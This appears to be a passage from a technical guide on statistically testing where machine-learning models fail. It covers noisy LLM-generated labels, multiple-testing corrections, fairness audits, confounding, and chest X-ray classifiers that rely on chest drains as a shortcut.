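Despite these errors, SemSlicer identified all seven slices on which a classifier did significantly worse than on the whole dataset, and raised one false alarm. It measured the size of the gaps less reliably. In CivilComments, the classifier was right on 83 per cent of the comments that human labels identified as being about gay people and 88 per cent of those that SemSlicer identified, compared with 94 per cent overall, so the labelling errors cut the gap roughly in half. The false alarm came from the hate-speech tests about gay people. The classifier was right on 71 per cent of them, slightly better than its overall 69 per cent, but on only 64 per cent of those that SemSlicer selected. SemSlicer may have included tests about trans people, on which the classifier was right 53 per cent of the time.

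Random labelling errors usually shrink a gap, but systematic errors can shrink it, enlarge it or create one where none exists. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that both kinds can distort later results even when the labels are highly accurate overall.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses whose results with human labels were known. The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31 per cent of the time and the smallest about half the time. The models missed real effects more often than they produced false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion was highest, approaching 70 per cent, for results near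 the significance threshold.

Researchers can also easily abuse their freedom to choose a model and a prompt. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one of the combinations they tried gave a significant result. They advise researchers to register the model and prompt in advance, which amounts to treating the labelling prompt as part of the membership rule. They also found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers combined human and machine labels without correction. For a slice with a few hundred candidates, labelling by hand may well be better.

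If the investigator has to use machine labels, they can check a sample by hand and correct the gap with the formula from the hat experiment. The sample has to resemble the holdout set, because *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that such corrections can fail when the two differ. Suppose a labeller recognises 90 per cent of snowy photographs and wrongly labels 5 per cent of the rest as snowy. Its "snow" labels would be right 95 per cent of the time in a check sample that is half snow, but only 49 per cent of the time in a holdout set that is 5 per cent snow. A correction based on the first figure would leave the estimated snow gap far too small. Drawing the check sample at random from the holdout set avoids this problem.

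### Testing many hypotheses

Testing many hypotheses on the holdout set produces false alarms, just as searching through many slices does. The first step in controlling them is to compute a p-value for each hypothesis, and a simple way to do this is a *permutation test*. The test leaves the model's errors unchanged and reassigns the label "in the slice" among the examples in every possible way. The p-value is the fraction of these assignments in which the gap in error rate between the slice and the other examples is at least as large as the real one.

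Suppose a model errs on five of ten photographs, including all four that show snow. There are 210 ways to choose four photographs out of ten. Five of these choices contain only errors, which gives the same gap in error rate between the chosen photographs and the rest as the snow photographs do. Another five contain no errors, which gives an equally large gap in the other direction. The p-value is therefore 10/210, or 0.048. For larger sets, a computer can calculate the p-value exactly or estimate it from random shuffles.

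The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5 per cent level by the number of hypotheses, so with 20 of them each has to reach 0.0025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 per cent, but it misses many real gaps. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* limits the *false discovery rate* instead, which here means the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the *L* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *r* for which

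*p*₍ᵣ₎ ≤ *q* · *r* / *L*

and reports the first *r* hypotheses, where *q* is the false discovery rate that the investigator will accept. Take five hypotheses with p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6, and let *q* be 0.05. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure reports three of them. Bonferroni requires 0.01 from each and would report only one.

Researchers who audit models for unfairness face the same problem, because they compare many groups defined by combinations of race, sex and age. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish *flagging* groups on which a model does badly from *certifying* groups on which it does well enough. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they set a stricter standard for certificates.

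To certify, the auditor resamples the audit data many times and records the largest deviation from the original results across all groups in each resample, scaled for group size. The 95th percentile of these deviations sets the margins for every group. In large samples, there is then only a 5 per cent chance that any of the bounds is wrong, however many groups the auditor examines and however much they overlap. This holds even for groups picked after seeing the data, as long as they come from a collection fixed beforehand. On COMPAS, this kind of audit gave a lower bound of 1.9 points for the difference between Black and white defendants' rates. That is below the later figure of 2.5, but this method allows for uncertainty in the white defendants' rate.

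Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to flag groups. On COMPAS, they set the false discovery rate limit at 10 per cent and looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. They prove that it keeps the false discovery rate within its limit in large samples if the groups do not overlap, or if the model's result on each example is either right or wrong. The second condition suits failure slices, which often overlap. The proof also assumes that the comparison rate is known in advance, which is rarely true, but in their simulations with estimated rates, the share of false flags stayed well below the limit.

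An auditor who has no list of groups can split the data, use a decision tree to find groups in one half, and flag them in the other. *FairTree* (2026) builds such trees, using either a permutation test or a fluctuation test to decide where each tree splits. The fluctuation test avoids the repeated shuffling that the permutation test requires.

Newer methods replace the resampling with empirical likelihood, which measures how much one must reweight the examples to fit a proposed gap. In simulations from *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 2,000 audits of ten groups took 50 minutes with resampling and about two seconds with the fastest new version. The paper's proof that false flags stay within the limit is narrower than the earlier proof because it covers only groups that do not overlap.

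The tolerance-based method has a strict version for formal findings and more sensitive versions for early warning. Tang and colleagues simulated audits of 26 groups whose gaps were all exactly at the tolerance, so any flag was false. The strict version raised at least one flag in 5 per cent of the audits, and the most sensitive version did so in 90 per cent. When every gap exceeded the tolerance by a fifth of a standard deviation, the strict version found 12 per cent of them and the sensitive one found 46 per cent. A sensitive version therefore suits the discovery set, where a false lead only means some further work, and the strict version suits the holdout set.

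### Shuffled decoys

Repantis and colleagues combine a screen for chance findings with a holdout check in a procedure called JANUS. They tried it on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, which correctly answered 102 of 160 questions about tables of staff, projects and renewal codes. Some questions required one lookup, from project to code, while others required three, from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. In one error, the model returned the vendor's key instead of going on to the code.

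The researchers listed ten yes-or-no properties of the questions in advance. Five were basic, such as having a long chain, and five were combinations. They split the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set of 80 questions each. In the discovery set they made 200 *decoys*, each by picking one of the properties at random and shuffling its yes and no labels across the questions. A decoy has no connection with the errors, so its error gap shows what chance can produce.

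JANUS then looks for a threshold τ on the size of the gap, in either direction. With *L* real properties and *K* decoys, of which *R*(τ) and *D*(τ) have gaps of at least τ, the estimated share of false findings is

(*L*/*K*) · *D*(τ) / max(1, *R*(τ))

The procedure picks the smallest threshold τ at which an estimated 10 per cent or less of the findings are due to chance. For example, if 6 of the 10 real properties and 12 of the 200 decoys reach some threshold, chance would account for about 10/200 × 12 = 0.6 of the 6 findings, or 10 per cent. Every property that reaches the chosen threshold is then tested on the holdout set, where the gap must have the same direction and be at least 10 points, with enough questions on both sides.

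Six properties passed:

| Property of the question | Gap in discovery (points) | Gap on holdout (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain and indirect question | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question and similar-looking rows | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain and similar-looking rows | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain and flattened tables | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the end of the tables | −25 | −30 |

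Five of the six involve the long chain, so they are probably not five separate faults. The researchers deliberately made these questions harder, so the experiment shows whether JANUS can recover a strong known pattern, not whether it can find an unknown one.

The long chain had the largest gap on the discovery set, 67 points, which fell to 48 on the holdout set. The largest gap in a list usually reflects some luck as well as a real effect, and the luck does not carry over to new questions. The three largest discovery gaps all shrank and the three smallest all grew, as one would expect if luck had influenced the order. But each gap compares only about 40 questions with 40 others, so a 19-point difference between the two halves could easily arise without any selection. The holdout figure is the one to report, because selection did not affect it.

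The fall was sharper in a run on another set of questions. Of the 34 properties, 20 had a discovery gap of at least 10 points, but only one exceeded 95 per cent of the decoys. That property was a high number of named entities in the text. The model's error rate on such texts was 36 points lower in discovery and 5 points lower on the holdout set.

That run used LongBench v2, a public test of reading long documents. In the main audits, JANUS confirmed nothing on LongBench v2 (115 questions, 41 properties) or on MuSiQue (150 questions, seven properties), where each question requires facts from several paragraphs. SliceLine, the attribute search described earlier, still returned groups with error rates of up to 93 per cent on LongBench v2, where the model got 51 per cent of all questions wrong.

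Repantis and colleagues found no advantage over ordinary permutation tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a 10 per cent limit selected the same six properties, and stricter tests selected two to four of them. All the selected properties also passed the holdout check. No method selected any properties on the public tests.

To measure false reports, the team shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that no property had a real connection to them, and reran the whole procedure after each shuffle. They also simulated data in which one property raised the error rate from a base of 40 per cent.

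| Audit | Any false report, JANUS | Any false report, Benjamini-Hochberg | JANUS confirms a true gap of 15 points | True gap JANUS needs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled questions | 3.3% | 1.4% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

The holdout check prevented many false reports. On LongBench v2, JANUS selected at least one false property in 23 per cent of the shuffled audits before the check. The small number of decoys largely explains this. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a single property passes only if its gap is larger than every decoy's. If all 141 gaps come from chance, the largest belongs to a real property about 29 per cent of the time (41/141), which is not far from the measured rate. In a similar run with 1,000 decoys, the rate of false reports after the holdout check fell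 from 8.4 to 3.7 per cent. Someone with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties may as well use permutation tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which don't require any decisions about decoys.

The team also split the same answers in 200 different ways. The long chain passed in all 200 splits, and the combination of all three difficulties passed in 132. This helps check whether a finding depends on one lucky split, but it adds no new evidence because every split uses the same answers.

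### How many examples a test needs

*Power* is the chance of detecting a gap that is really there. To compare error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in two groups of equal size, each group needs about

*n* = ( *z*_α √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*_β √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) )² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

examples, where *p̄* is the average of the two rates, *z*_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and *z*_β is 0.84 for 80 per cent power. For error rates of 10 and 20 per cent, this gives about 200 examples per group. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 hypotheses, *z*_α rises to 3.02 and the number to about 380. Testing 20 hypotheses instead of one therefore takes about twice as many examples per group, not 20 times as many.

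These figures are for showing that the gap is not zero. Showing that it exceeds a threshold takes more examples, because the number needed depends on the distance between the true gap and the threshold. If the true gap is 10 points and the hypothesis is that it exceeds 5, that distance is half the distance from zero, and each group needs nearly 800 examples. If the true gap equals the threshold, no number of examples will settle whether the gap exceeds it. A sensible threshold is therefore the smallest gap that would matter in use, which may be well below the gap seen in discovery.

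Rare slices require large random samples. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) points out that if a group makes up 1 per cent of the data, a random sample has to be 100 times as large as the number needed from that group. If 1 per cent of stop-sign photographs show snow, getting 200 snowy ones would take 20,000 photographs. Adding more photographs without snow helps only a little. Even with an unlimited supply of them, detecting the difference between failure rates of 10 and 20 per cent would take about 125 photographs with snow. Collecting snowy photographs deliberately is usually easier, and the test remains valid as long as nobody selects them by whether the model fails.

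### Reading a null result

Suppose a model errs on 12 of 40 examples in a slice and on 6 of 40 outside it. The gap is 15 points, and the interval runs from about −3 to 33. The result is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the best estimate is still that the model errs twice as often inside the slice. The test rules out only a gap much above 33 points.

The empirical-likelihood audit by Tang and colleagues issues a "certificate of fairness" if the data do not contradict the claim that every gap is zero, so almost any model would receive one if the sample were small enough. Cherian and Candès issue a certificate only when the data rule out an unacceptable gap, which is harder with a small sample. If the true error rate is 10 per cent both inside and outside a slice, an investigator needs about 140 examples in each group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a gap of 10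 points.

The same reasoning applies to the public tests that JANUS examined. On LongBench v2, JANUS had about a 4 per cent chance of confirming a true gap of 15 points, so its failure to confirm a gap there is almost no evidence against one of that size. Repantis and colleagues say their results cannot rule out such gaps. Noisy slice labels make a null result even weaker evidence.

A narrow interval around zero is much stronger evidence, but it applies only to the rule as written and the population the examples came from. A detector that does no worse in snow overall may still fail on snowy nights if they are a small part of the snow slice.

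## Telling the named feature apart from what accompanies it

A gap in error rates that reappears on a holdout set supports a claim about where the model fails, but the feature named in the membership rule may only accompany the one that causes the errors. Repantis and colleagues confirmed six error patterns with JANUS, their screening and retesting procedure. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an error rate of 57.5 per cent on questions that combined a long chain of lookups with flattened tables (tables written out as running text), compared with 29.2 per cent on all other questions. A reader could easily conclude that flattened tables confuse the model.

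Repantis and colleagues did not compare flattened and ordinary tables among long-chain questions alone, but the counts can be calculated from their published percentages and totals. The model made 58 errors on 160 questions, and 52 of those errors were on the 80 questions with a long chain. Among those 80, it made 23 errors on the 40 with flattened tables and 29 on the 40 with ordinary tables.

| Questions | Errors | Error rate |
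|---|---|---|
| Long chain, flattened tables | 23 of 40 | 57.5% |
| Long chain, ordinary tables | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| Short chain | 6 of 80 | 7.5% |

Among long-chain questions, the error rate was 15 points lower with flattened tables. The 95 per cent interval for this difference runs from about −36 to +6 points, so the data do not show that flattening helps, but they give no reason to think it hurts. The original gap arose because "all other questions" included the 80 short-chain questions, which the model nearly always got right.

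The same subtraction works for the other confirmed combinations:

| Combined with a long chain | Gap against all other questions (points) | Gap against other long-chain questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect question | +48 | +15 |
| Indirect question and similar-looking rows | +39 | +7 |
| Similar-looking rows | +35 | −5 |
| Flattened tables | +28 | −15 |

With so few questions, none of the gaps in the last column is clearly different from zero. Repantis and colleagues warn that a confirmed combination may have no effect beyond those of its parts.

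Chain length does not explain why the model did better when the needed rows were near the end of the tables. In the same answers, SliceLine found an error rate of 88 per cent on long-chain questions whose needed rows were not near the end. If these were half of the long-chain questions, as the other counts suggest, the model got 35 of these 40 wrong, and 17 of the 40 whose needed rows were near the end. The gap among long-chain questions would then be 45 points, compared with 28 points over all questions.

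### Comparing like with like

Splitting the questions by chain length is an example of *stratifying*, which means dividing the examples by a suspected confounder and measuring the gap within each part. Suppose a detector misses more stop signs in snow, but most of the snowy photographs were taken at night.

| | Missed in snow | Missed without snow | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 66 of 150 (44%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 4 |
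| Day | 6 of 50 (12%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 2 |
| All | 72 of 200 (36%) | 140 of 800 (17.5%) | 18.5 |

To get a single figure, the investigator averages the gaps:

adjusted gap = Σₖ *wₖ* (*e*₁ₖ − *e*₀ₖ)

where *e*₁ₖ and *e*₀ₖ are the error rates with and without the feature in stratum *k*, and the weights *wₖ* add up to 1. Three quarters of the snowy photographs were taken at night, so weighting by their mix gives 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5 points. Weighting by the mix of all 1,000 photographs gives 2.7 points. The first figure describes the slice and the second describes the whole collection, so the investigator should say which one the hypothesis is about. Darkness accounts for most of the original 18.5 points, but the interval around 3.5 runs from about −5 to 12, so snow could still matter.

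*Matching* pairs each snowy photograph with a similar one that has no snow. If both photographs in each pair come from the same time of day, the detector will miss about 65 of the 200 snow-free partners, or 32.5 per cent, which again leaves a gap of 3.5 points. Matching is convenient when several properties have to agree at once, such as time of day, road type and sign size, but here it leaves 600 photographs unused.

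*Reweighting* keeps every photograph but makes some count for more than others. Each night photograph without snow counts as 150/200 = 0.75 and each day photograph without snow as 50/600 = 0.083, so that the two groups have the same mix. The weighted miss rate is 32.5 per cent once more. Uneven weights waste some of the data. The *effective sample size*,

(Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

is 343 in this example, so the 800 photographs without snow carry about as much information as 343 equally weighted ones.

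All three methods assume that the investigator has recorded every property that accompanies the feature and affects the errors. If snowy photographs also come from an older camera and nobody recorded the camera, the adjusted gap still includes any effect of the camera. Each method also needs *overlap*, meaning examples with and without the feature at every level of the confounder. If there were only five night photographs without snow, each would have to stand in for 30 snowy ones, and a single lucky detection would change the result a lot.

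Each method also has its own weaknesses. Stratifying treats all examples in a stratum as alike, so a "night" stratum lumps dusk together with midnight. The number of strata also grows quickly, and ten yes-or-no properties make 1,024. Matching depends on what counts as similar enough. Reweighting on many properties usually requires a model that predicts whether an example has the feature, and errors in that model carry over into the weights.

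Holding too many features equal is also a mistake. Snow lowers the contrast of a photograph, and low contrast may be why the detector fails. Matching on contrast would then remove the effect that the hypothesis is about. Software cannot detect this mistake from the data, because a consequence of snow and a feature that merely accompanies snow can have the same correlations. The investigator has to know from other evidence whether snow causes the feature.

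Hospitals are a common confounder in medical data. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers on images from two hospitals that record race. All 552 Hispanic or Latino test patients came from one hospital, and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian test patients came from the other. Comparing racial groups across the pooled patients would therefore partly compare hospitals, so the team compared them within each hospital.

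Within each hospital, none of the 117 classifiers differed significantly in AUC between racial groups. But each classifier used one decision threshold for all patients, and at that threshold the false positive rate did differ significantly for 107 classifiers in one hospital and 54 in the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false positives per 100 healthy X-rays, respectively. Because these comparisons were made within each hospital, differences between the hospitals can't explain the gaps. A hypothesis also has to name its measure, since "the model does worse for this group" was supported for false positives but not for AUC.

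### Unequal results from an ideal model

Even a model that nobody could improve may have a higher error rate in one group than in another. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* for the *Bayes-optimal* model, which predicts each example's true probability of a positive outcome given the model's inputs.

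Imagine such a model for collapsed lungs. On clear X-rays, the true probability of a collapse is either 5 or 95 per cent, and on hazy ones it is either 30 or 70 per cent, with the two values equally common in each case. If the model reports a collapse whenever the probability is above 50 per cent, it will be wrong on 5 per cent of the clear images and 30 per cent of the hazy ones. Now suppose that 80 per cent of the X-rays from ordinary wards are clear but only 40 per cent of those from intensive care. The error rates are

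wards: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 per cent

intensive care: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 30 = 20 per cent

Intensive care images form a failure slice with an error gap of 10 points, even though the model treats identical images identically and predicts as accurately as each image allows.

The gap can be far larger. In one of the simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, the probability of a positive outcome is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*/2)) in both groups, where *x* is a single measurement with a standard deviation of 1. It averages −2 in one group and 0 in the other. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the ideal model would find about 60 per cent of the positive cases in the group that averages 0 and about 4 per cent in the group that averages −2.

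To find out whether some property accounts for a gap, Pfohl and colleagues test a *conditional independence*,

{*R*, *Y*} ⊥ *A* | *V*

where *R* is the model's score, *Y* the true outcome, *A* the group and *V* the property held equal. It means that among examples with the same *V*, knowing the group says nothing further about the score and the outcome. If that holds, any measure computed from scores and outcomes will be equal across groups once they have the same mix of *V*. What to choose for *V* depends on how the groups differ:

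| How the groups differ | What to hold equal |
|---|---|
| The mix of inputs differs, but the same input means the same risk (*covariate shift*) | The inputs |
| The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both (*label shift*) | The true outcome, provided the model is not told the group |
| The same input means a different risk in each group | The score, provided the model is optimal for each group |

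Their test uses a weighted evaluation. For a group *a*, it computes

*T* = (average error in group *a*) − (weighted average error over everyone)

where each example's weight is proportional to the probability that an example with its value of *V* belongs to group *a*. Error can be replaced by another performance measure. Suppose the hospital has 100 X-rays from wards and 100 from intensive care. A third of the 120 clear images and three quarters of the 80 hazy ones come from intensive care, so these fractions are the weights. The weighted error over everyone is

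(120 × ⅓ × 5 + 80 × ¾ × 30) / (120 × ⅓ + 80 × ¾) = 20 per cent

This equals the error rate in intensive care, so *T* is 0 and haze accounts for the whole gap. The weights are probabilities, so they cannot exceed 1, which avoids the extreme values produced by dividing by a small probability. On real data, the team also computes a confidence interval for *T* by resampling the test examples.

They tried this on California census records, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in the inputs explained a good part of the gaps between groups for a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, but less for a model that predicts whether someone has public health insurance. Adding each person's race or ethnicity to the second model's inputs also improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the other inputs relate to coverage differently in different groups.

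A *T* of zero does not show that a gap is unavoidable. Suppose a poor model gets 50 per cent of hazy X-rays wrong, when 30 per cent is achievable. The error rates rise to 14 per cent in the wards and 32 per cent in intensive care, but *T* is still 0 because haze accounts for the difference. So "haze, not intensive care" may be the right feature claim even if the developers could fix much of the problem. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also warn that both ordinary comparisons and their own tests may be invalid if the data are a biased sample of the population of interest.

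Holding the entire input equal does not work when the group can be predicted almost perfectly from the input, because few comparable examples remain. Chest X-rays come close to this when the groups are men and women. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, trained small neural networks to predict a patient's sex from the embeddings of six X-ray models, and reached AUCs of 0.86 to 0.97. An investigator explaining a gap between men and women therefore has to pick a specific property to hold equal, such as the presence of a chest drain.

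### From a slice to the sex gap

Olesen and colleagues did this for the unexplained difference in how well models detect collapsed lungs in men and women. They trained an image classifier on the NIH and CheXpert collections, using one X-ray per patient and equal numbers of men and women. They set aside the images with drain labels and randomly split the rest into training, validation and test sets ten times.

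Their slice discovery method clusters images by the classifier's own representation, shortened to 128 numbers by an extra layer trained on the same task. It handles X-rays with and without a collapsed lung separately, so each cluster has mostly one kind of error. It ranks the clusters by the *Brier score*,

(1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

where *pᵢ* is the predicted probability of disease and *yᵢ* is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. To avoid picking a cluster that is extreme by luck, they resampled the images in each one and chose the worst slice by the lower end of its range of scores and the best by the upper end.

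The best and worst slices differed in how many of their patients had drains, which suggested the familiar hypothesis that the classifier uses drains as a shortcut. One sentence in the paper reports this difference in the opposite direction from what a shortcut would produce, but that is probably a mistake, because the scores by drain status fit the hypothesis. The classifier did worse on patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, and on patients with a drain but no collapsed lung.

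The team then compared the classifier's confidence in a collapse between patients with and without drains, separately for men and women and for those with and without the disease. Confidence was higher with a drain in every group. Because the comparison was stratified, neither sex nor diagnosis can explain the difference.

The next step was to ask whether men and women differ in how often they have drains:

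| Images with drain labels | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, collapsed lung | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, collapsed lung | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no collapsed lung | 23.0% | 14.7% |

If the classifier relies on drains, these figures imply opposite gaps between men and women in the two collections. Among patients with a collapsed lung in the NIH images, men more often have a drain that helps the classifier detect the condition, so it should do better for men. Among patients without a collapsed lung in CheXpert, men more often have a drain that could cause a false alarm, so it should do better for women. Weng and colleagues found this reversal, which is strong evidence for drains over anatomy as the explanation.

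Olesen and colleagues used CheXpert to test directly whether reliance on drains causes the sex gap in performance. AUC differed significantly between men and women on test images with the natural mix of drains (*p* < 0.001), but not after the team equalised the share of men and women with drains (*p* > 0.1). They conclude that reliance on drains causes a large part of the gap.

### How much the drain test establishes

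A *p*-value above 0.1 is not evidence that men and women now get equal results. If balancing reduced a gap in AUC from 0.04 to 0.02, the original gap could be significant and the remaining one not, even though half of the original gap was still unexplained. A better test would estimate how much the gap shrank, with a confidence interval.

The *p*-values also treat ten related results as independent. The team compared ten AUCs for men with ten for women, one pair for each random split. Each training set contains 60 per cent of the same pool, so any two share about 60 per cent of their images. The drain-labelled images stayed out of all the splits, so the ten classifiers were probably scored on largely the same 972 CheXpert images. If so, the low *p*-value shows that the gap recurs when the classifier is retrained, but it is much weaker evidence that the gap would recur with new patients. Running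 50 splits would probably lower the *p*-value further without adding any patients.

Sampling patients introduces considerable uncertainty. If the 972 images divide evenly by sex and diagnosis and the AUC is about 0.80, the difference in AUC between men and women has a margin of error of roughly 0.06. A test that resampled patients, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, would account for this uncertainty.

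Balancing drains between men and women also does not separate the effect of the drain from the effects of whatever accompanies it. Patients with drains have had treatment, may be more seriously ill and may be more likely to have their X-ray taken in bed, so balancing drains partly balances these properties too. Olesen and colleagues also noticed that other diseases were unevenly distributed between the best and worst slices, but did not test this as a rival explanation because drains seemed to explain most of the gap. The study therefore gives good evidence that something about drains, and not sex itself, distinguishes the errors, but weaker evidence that the drain itself is responsible rather than something that accompanies it.

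A confounder can also be too small to explain a gap. CheXNet's AUC was 0.17 higher for collapsed lungs with a drain than for those without. If the NIH classifier had a similar weakness, the 6.7-point difference in how often men and women have drains would produce an AUC gap of about 0.17 × 0.067, or 0.01. A much larger sex gap in the NIH images would need a further explanation. The team did not repeat the balanced test on those images.

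The location claim, that the classifier does worse for one sex, holds whatever the explanation. The classifier will still do worse for that sex at any hospital whose patients have drains in the same proportions as CheXpert's. The hospital learns from the explanation only that working on drains is more promising than changing the number of women in the training data.

The same paper contains a second, weaker case. The team repeated the search with *atelectasis*, in which part of the lung deflates. They noticed that many patients in the best and worst slices had ECG cables, the wires of a heart monitor. They drew 100 images at random from each slice and recorded whether cables were visible.

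| Patients | Cables in the worst slice | Cables in the best slice |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

The pattern is consistent with the classifier treating cables as a sign of disease. But the labels came from the same slices that suggested this hypothesis, so they confirm what the team had already seen and do not test the hypothesis on new data. The paper also does not report whether the labellers knew which slice each image came from.

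More importantly, the table gives the share of each slice that has cables, but a claim about where the errors occur requires the error rate among all images with cables. As with the missed zebras, the classifier may do well on most images that fit the description. To test the claim, someone would have to label cables in a random sample of new images and compare error rates with and without them. Because patients on a heart monitor are often in bed, the comparison should also be between patients in the same position.

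Olesen and colleagues present the cables as a possible explanation, and the evidence supports little more than that. Later authors have sometimes been less careful with the drain result. Bissoto and colleagues cite it for the general claim that differences between men and women are often driven by properties such as support devices. In their own study of enlarged hearts, the classifier's AUC was 0.86 for men and 0.85 for women, so there was almost no sex gap to explain.

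### Later evidence on drains and sex

Studies from 2025 and 2026 agree much more about drains than about sex differences. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better performance for men in CheXpert, the NIH images and PadChest, a Spanish collection. But Lotfinia and colleagues found a significant sex difference in AUC in only one chest X-ray dataset, and Sourget and colleagues found only small differences between men and women. These studies cover different models and several diseases, so they do not contradict the CheXpert result, but they suggest that there is no single sex gap for drains to explain and that an investigator should first confirm the gap in the model being studied.

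Sourget and colleagues also tested their six models on collapsed lungs with and without drains. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most cases with few false alarms, and rescaled it so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five of the models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher with drains. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, had done no better than chance at detecting collapsed lungs in the study's main test, so its score had little room to fall without drains.

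A remaining rival explanation is that drained collapses are easier to see. Results from Rueckel and colleagues had already made size an unlikely reason. In the images Li and colleagues used, drains were also slightly less common in the largest quarter of collapses (71 per cent) than in the smallest (77 per cent).

Li and colleagues also had models outline small collapses, a task in which the drain is little help. They scored the outlines by the *Dice coefficient*, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of the two areas. The best model scored 0.25 on collapses with a drain and 0.31 on those without. If drained collapses were easier to see, the model would probably outline them better too. The comparison is imperfect because the drain may obscure part of the image, but the result fits a shortcut better than a difference in visibility.

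In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) connect the drain problem to how an ideal model would behave. They selected CheXpert training images so that 75 per cent of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75 per cent of those without a collapse had none. If half the patients have a collapsed lung, the chance of a collapse is 75 per cent for patients with a drain and 25 per cent for the others. A model must use the drain to predict accurate probabilities on such data.

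The classifier's AUC was 0.995 on test images that followed the training pattern. It fell to 0.23 on images that reversed the pattern, where only the patients without a collapse had drains. An AUC of 0.23 is far worse than guessing, which would give 0.5, and means the classifier usually ranked a drained patient without a collapse above an undrained patient with one.

The team then corrected the scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. In terms of odds, the correction is

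new odds = old odds × (1 − π) / π

where π is the share of the group that has the disease. A drained patient who scored 60 per cent has odds of 1.5, which fall to 0.5, or a probability of 33 per cent. An undrained patient who scored 40 per cent rises to 67 per cent. The correction can therefore reverse their order. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a curve for each group instead of using this formula alone, and the AUC became 0.73 on both kinds of test image.

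This indicates that the classifier had also learned something about the disease itself, which the drain was masking. Using the method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. The test split had only 100 images. The drain labels came from another classifier, and the team kept only the images on which it was most confident, so the drains were probably more conspicuous than usual. The team also chose the strength of the correlation, so the size of the effect does not generalize to ordinary data.

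A simple way to check whether a detector relies on drains is to compare how common drains are among its false alarms and among all patients without the disease. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that develops medical models from a clinician's instructions. In the agent's first detector of collapsed lungs, 40 per cent of false alarms were on images with a drain, compared with the 16 per cent expected if drains played no role. A false alarm was therefore about 3.5 times as likely with a drain as without one. After the agent redesigned the detector to rely less on drains, the share fell to 19 per cent, and a false alarm was about 1.2 times as likely with a drain.

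The team also measured reliance on drains with a *partial correlation*, which shows how closely two quantities move together when a third is held fixed. It fell from 0.53 to 0.07. Even a partial correlation of zero would not rule out a shortcut entirely, because it captures only straight-line relationships and a detector could use drains in some patients and not in others.

A classifier can rely heavily on drains and still have similar AUCs for patients with and without them. This can happen if each AUC compares sick and healthy patients with the same drain status, because a drain then cannot help to tell them apart. It may explain an apparent exception in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, where Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the features of MedCLIP, one of the six models in the Sourget study. On NIH images,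 the AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without, and the group sizes suggest that each AUC was calculated this way. Comparing undrained patients with a collapse to drained patients without one, as Rudolph and colleagues did, would reveal any heavy reliance on drains.

The drain labels themselves need checking. For patients without a collapsed lung, Pedersen and colleagues used labels that Sourget and colleagues had generated with a neural network. These labels mark 46 per cent of such patients as having a drain, compared with 11 per cent in the images that Li and colleagues used. Pedersen and colleagues also examined five images by eye and found drains in three that the network had marked as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate.

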